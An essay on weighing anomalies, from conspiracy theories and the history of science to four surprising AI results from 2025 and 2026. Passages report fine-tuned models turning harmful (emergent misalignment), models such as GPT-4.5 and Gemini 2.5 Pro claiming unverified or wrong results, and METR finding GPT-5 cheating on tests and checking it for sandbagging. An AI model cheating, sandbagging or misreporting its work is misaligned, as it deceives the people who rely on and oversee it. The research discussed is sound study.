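A person who believes the government staged a bombing may be very interested in details that don't fit. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, calls such details "errant data" and distinguishes those that the official account leaves unexplained from those that would contradict it if true. His main case is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. The official account did not explain early news reports that a federal agency had been warned. Timothy McVeigh, the man convicted of the bombing, had driven away in a car without licence plates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a capable plotter.

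Keeley, a philosopher, thinks that scientists are right to pursue errant data. But he points out that errant data alone are not a serious problem for a theory, because some of the available data will be false and even the best theory shouldn't fit them all. An anomaly may also have a likelihood ratio close to one. Driving without plates is strange for a bomber, but it is also strange for an innocent man, so it does little to favour either story. Conspiracy theories have anomalies too, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) observes, and their supporters seldom collect those as energetically.

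Keeley thinks the real fault of such theories is the growing distrust they require. If one agency covered up its part in the bombing, the FBI should have found out. Because the FBI reported nothing, the theory has to include it in the plot, and soon the press as well. If three further institutions each had an independent 10 per cent chance of joining the cover-up, a theory that needs all three would be a thousand times less probable than the original suspicion.

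Keeley is less convincing when he says that a lack of evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" a conspiracy theory because conspirators hide their tracks. Earl Warren made this mistake about the absence of sabotage. If conspirators are good at hiding their tracks, a lack of evidence counts less against a plot, but it still doesn't support the claim that there is one.

### Setting anomalies aside

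Galef takes the idea of accumulating anomalies from Thomas Kuhn, but Kuhn also defended scientists who leave anomalies alone. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn 1996, first published in 1962) describes "normal science" as the routine work of extending a field's accepted theory. There are always some discrepancies, and a scientist who stopped to examine every one would get little done. For about sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was correct and the calculations had been wrong.

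The philosopher Karl Popper pitied the normal scientist as "a victim of indoctrination". Mayo (1996) replies that normal science is an effective basis for severe testing, meaning tests that a theory would probably fail if it were false. People who have worked out in detail what a theory predicts are the most likely to notice when it goes wrong.

Kuhn's point limits Galef's advice without contradicting it. Astronomers set the problem of the moon's motion aside and kept using Newton's theory, but they never pretended that its predictions matched the observations. Galef gives no rule for choosing which anomalies deserve time. It is sensible to make an easy check even on a weak anomaly, and a laborious one when a great deal depends on the theory.

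### Anomalies that nobody recognises

Lightman and Gingerich argue in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992) that scientists recognise some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. By the early seventeenth century, anyone with a decent map could have seen that South America and Africa fit together like jigsaw pieces. Most geologists treated this as a curiosity until the 1960s, when plate tectonics explained how continents could move. Similarly, astronomers knew for centuries that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn appear to move backwards only when they are opposite the sun. Ptolemy's earth-centred system assumed this coincidence without explaining it. Copernicus's system explained it by geometry, and no astronomer called the old assumption a problem until Gemma Frisius did so afterwards.

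If this is right, waiting to feel confused won't be enough, because these facts confused hardly anyone. The reason may be that a likelihood ratio needs two explanations, and before there was a workable account of moving continents, geologists had little to compare with coincidence. Chinn and Brewer describe a study of adolescents who believed that an object's weight determined how much water it displaced. Many kept that belief through a series of experiments that contradicted it, but gave it up once someone told them the correct principle. So a person stuck on an anomaly may do better to look for another theory than to keep studying the anomaly.

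Lightman and Gingerich acknowledge that scientists recognise some anomalies quickly, such as the particles that bounced back from atoms in Ernest Rutherford's experiments and overturned the existing model of the atom. Even in their own examples, a few people noticed the anomaly early. Alexander von Humboldt suggested around 1800 that the lands around the Atlantic had once been joined, and others proposed it again later in the century. Their colleagues knew of the observation but didn't take it seriously.

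The examples are also chosen in hindsight. The sun and the moon look almost exactly the same size from the earth, which is as striking as the fit of the continents. As far as anyone knows, this is a coincidence, so historians of science have no reason to write about the astronomers who dismissed it.

### Hunches that are usually wrong

One commenter said that people remember the hunches that proved right. The remedy is to keep a written count of all hunches, right or wrong, and of the false reports that caused no unease. Unease can be worth heeding even if the count shows that it is usually wrong. Suppose someone hears 200 stories, 10 of them false, and feels uneasy about 8 of the false ones and 19 of the true ones. The unease is wrong 19 times out of 27, but a story that causes it has about a 30 per cent chance of being false, compared with 5 per cent for a story picked at random. That is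 enough to justify asking another question, though not to call anyone a liar.

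## Applying the advice to surprising AI results

People who train AI models often can't predict what a change in training will do, so they regularly encounter anomalies. Each time, the theory may be wrong, the report may be wrong, or the result may be due to chance. Researchers had to choose among these explanations for four surprising results from 2025 and 2026. All four illustrate the advice, but only one, a set of puzzles that language models failed to solve, comes from someone who invoked Yudkowsky's maxim.

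### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its attempts at a task, which makes similar attempts more likely. In mathematics, a program can check each final answer, so researchers reward the correct ones. The usual theory is that the model improves because the rewards carry information about which attempts were right, so random rewards should not improve it.

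In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The 21.4-point gain means the model solved 107 more problems, too many to explain by lucky guesses. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), rewarding wrong answers, or only the right layout, also produced significant gains.

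The next step was to try other models. Llama, from Meta, and OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. If random rewards could teach mathematics, these models should have learned some too, so the cause seemed to be something about Qwen.

One suspicion was contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were already in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether models given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem could supply the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8 per cent. A model that has never seen a problem will seldom guess how its wording ends, so the likelihood ratio strongly favours contamination. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American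 school competition held after Alibaba had released the Qwen model.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* builds on this by hypothesising that such rewards push Qwen from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers. A rival explanation, which doesn't require stored answers, is that the training method "clips" each update, limiting how far one step can change the probability of a piece of text. Under random rewards, increases and decreases in probability should cancel out, but clipping can leave a bias towards whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen tends to work through mathematics in the style of computer code, and that habit may help it reach correct answers.

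*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies clipping, and argues that it mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. The paper argues that its training data are clean because none of the datasets appears among Qwen's listed sources. But clean training data would not help much if the model had already seen the test problems.

A later comparison between model families came out differently. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a version of OLMo-2 went from 20.5 per cent accuracy to as much as 68.5 per cent after 500 steps of training with random rewards. It trained on strings of random tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) instead of real questions, so it had no answers to recall during training. The large gain came only when the prompt kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the work and put the answer on its own line. Qwen2.5-7B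 and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Part of the rise may come from models learning the useful skill of formatting answers so that the scoring program can read them, rather than from getting better at maths.

The usual theory needs revising whichever explanation is right, because a higher score after training doesn't show that the model learned anything from the rewards. Researchers still disagree about why the scores rise, and *Checking the Checkers* attributes this partly to differences in the prompts, clipping and models that studies used.

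### Insecure code and harmful answers

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Someone who fine-tunes a model on code with security holes would expect it to write more such code. Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and their models also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. These models come from different companies, so a quirk of one product is unlikely to be the cause.

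Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, which counts against the dull explanation that any fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. The effect also didn't appear when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, so insecure code doesn't seem to be harmful training material in every context. That control changed the apparent reason for writing the code, which was still insecure. The models seem to have learned from the examples something about what sort of assistant hands over unsafe code without a good reason.

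The result can look inevitable once someone has heard this explanation. Betley and colleagues checked that experts had not predicted it, which is better evidence that it was surprising than anyone's memory of being surprised.

The theory was wrong, because narrow training can have broad effects. The controls provide less evidence about what changes inside the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of safety alignment, and any account of that kind has to explain why framing the same sort of code differently prevents the erosion.

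### Puzzles that defeated language models

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025) describes simple tasks that large language models (LLMs) kept getting wrong. He had expected the models to succeed because of everything else they could do, and because a schoolchild could manage many of the tasks.

One was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a grid of nine squares. Sotala asked five models for the shortest route from one arrangement to another. Claude 3.7 lost track of the pieces, and the other four each made at least one diagonal move, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 claimed that its "carefully reasoned and optimized" solution of 30 moves was the shortest, but the minimum is 15. Yet when Sotala began by asking Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a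 program that found the 15-move solution.

Models also asked several questions at once when told to ask one at a time. OpenAI's o1 repeatedly lost at noughts and crosses to the same strategy. In a story Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, but later in the scene she touched the object in her pocket.

Sotala inferred that the models were applying stock patterns without examining the specific problem, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could handle real novelty, would need new breakthroughs. Readers offered less drastic explanations. Models trained mostly on text might be weak at spatial reasoning in particular, much as people fall for optical illusions, or they might be unreliable in ways that were already improving. Another reader questioned one of the anomalies. Sotala had thought it senseless for Claude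 to have federal agents pose as health inspectors, but real law enforcement agencies sometimes pose as other agencies.

He links to Yudkowsky's post and echoes it in explaining why models flatter their users. A model that can explain any outcome equally well can base its answer only on what the user wants to hear. But he came close to breaking the rule himself when he called the failures strong evidence that LLMs needed a breakthrough, but wrote that later success at the same tasks would provide "zero evidence" against this.

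Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would fail such tasks 90 per cent of the time if a breakthrough were needed and 30 per cent if not. A failure would then favour the need for a breakthrough by three to one, and a success would count against it by seven to one. Sotala treated failures and successes differently because AI companies might read his post and train their models on those tasks. A success after such training would be weak evidence, but a success where no such training could have happened should still count.

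Almost immediately after Sotala published the post, a commenter gave the sliding puzzle to o1, a model older than the post. It wrote a search program and found the answer. o3 did the same, and o4-mini also solved the puzzle. OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini the day after the post, too soon to have trained them on it. However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search but reported 23 moves without running it.

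Sotala's response to the objections is a good example of what Galef recommends. He had been 70 per cent confident that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, wouldn't change the overall picture. While replying to a commenter, he tried assuming the opposite and listed ways a model could learn to catch each kind of mistake. His confidence fell to "something like 30% at most", and he edited the post to say so.

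Later models did better on similar tasks. In August 2025 a commenter found that GPT-5 still lost at noughts and crosses in the usual way, while the version that reasons before answering blocked the trap and won. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds that leading models from the second half of 2026 tend to be much better at visual reasoning than earlier ones. That is relevant to the spatial failures, although drawing a good picture is a different task from sliding pieces around a grid.

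Sotala's broader prediction is a better test because nobody can train a model on the answer to an unsolved problem. He expected models to keep improving at benchmarks while "failing to produce much in the way of novel results". By late 2026 they had solved open problems in mathematics. One of these, which the LessWrong user gw (2026) abbreviates as "NS" in *gw's Shortform*, is presumably the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. That part of his prediction was wrong. The models' failures were real, but he concluded too much from them. He also doubted that models would generalise beyond mathematics, programming and logic, and a proof doesn't test that.

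### A faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score those predictions. The score, called the loss or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions.

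On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this number in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted AI developers to use the number as a shared measure for safety standards. Two days later, the evaluation group METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), reported that the record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token grew by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

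The bend might be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The blogger doubts it but grants that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts code into longer tokens, each token is harder to guess, and the newer models will look worse than they are unless OpenAI corrected for it. That could make the trend before 2026 look too flat and the ratio of seven too large, but it couldn't cause a sudden fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

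Changes in the training data are harder to rule out. A company that adds more code to its training data will lower its model's loss on code without necessarily making the model better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared small models trained with the methods and public data of different years. Because the training data varied, they did not rank the models by loss on a fixed text. On ordinary benchmarks, better data had multiplied efficiency by 12 between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs by 3.7. We can't separate the effects of data and model design using OpenAI's record.

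Chance could also explain the bend. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has four adjustable numbers, counting the date of the bend, instead of two. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post about a different series, first checked whether a bent line fitted better, and a commenter asked, "Isn't this always the case?" With so few models, the new slope would be more convincing if it predicted the loss of models that weren't used to fit it.

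If the bend is real, the exciting explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. gw proposes a duller one and faults METR for leaving it out. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models in quick succession. The record fits this rather well. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, while GPT-4.5, a larger model, had already reached about the level of the much later GPT-5.5. So OpenAI could reach that level just by training a larger model before the supposed acceleration, and "seven times faster" compares its progress while catching up with its progress while pretraining was stalled.

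Raschka would like to see the same plot against training computation. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI has just used more computation. If they lie well below it, the company has found better methods or better data, and the next question is whether people or AI systems found them. Dated records of which researchers or systems produced each change would help to answer it.

A second company's record is also useful, since a stall at OpenAI shouldn't bend anyone else's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss on 4 December. It also falls over time, but only a bend of similar size at about the same date would suggest that OpenAI's stall doesn't fully explain the result. For now, the evidence best supports a real improvement of uncertain size, with a good part of it probably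 due to OpenAI catching up.

### Checks for AI results

Rerunning the experiment is the easiest check. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a result that appears with only one of five seeds is probably chance. Patel and Han used several seeds because their benchmark scores were noisy. One of Sotala's commenters played chess against three OpenAI models and was surprised that the newer ones did worse. o4-mini was checkmated within six moves and o3 after 16, while the older GPT-4o played 24 decent moves before it hallucinated anything. The commenter played only one game against each model, so the first step would be to play more games.

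Testing another model family can show whether the effect is specific to the first, but only if the rest of the set-up stays the same. After other researchers trained OLMo2 differently, its earlier failure to benefit from random rewards no longer looked like a clear answer.

To check for contamination, one can ask the model to complete half-finished test problems, or test it on new problems written after its training ended. New problems are better, because a model may have learned from a problem without being able to recite it.

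Scoring errors can make a success look like a failure, or the reverse. Sotala once asked Claude Opus 4 to check whether a coach's messages stayed within a ten-sentence maximum, and it repeatedly marked messages as violations because they had fewer than ten sentences. Anyone who relied on its scoring without reading the messages would have wrongly reported that the coach had failed.

That is a reason to read the transcripts, the full record of what a model wrote. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning during tests. The review found many cases of cheating, which can make a score too high. It also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, which would make a score too low.

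People explain away unexpected failures as well as unexpected successes. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models broke down on harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, argued in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* in Communications of the ACM that this showed the models can't reason reliably beyond what they have been trained on. Willison replied that long versions of the puzzle can make models run out of output tokens, and he didn't think the paper was worth digging into.

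The shortest solution takes 1,023 moves for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15, so a model could plausibly run out of room. One can check by reading the moves it listed. If they are correct up to the point where the list stops, the model has not failed at the puzzle, as it would have by making an illegal move on line 40. Without that check, people can use "it ran out of tokens" to excuse any failure, just as they can use "it was in the training data" to dismiss any success.

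The advice also applies when expected progress doesn't appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. It suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If this is right, relaxing the restrictions on the same tasks should make the acceleration appear.
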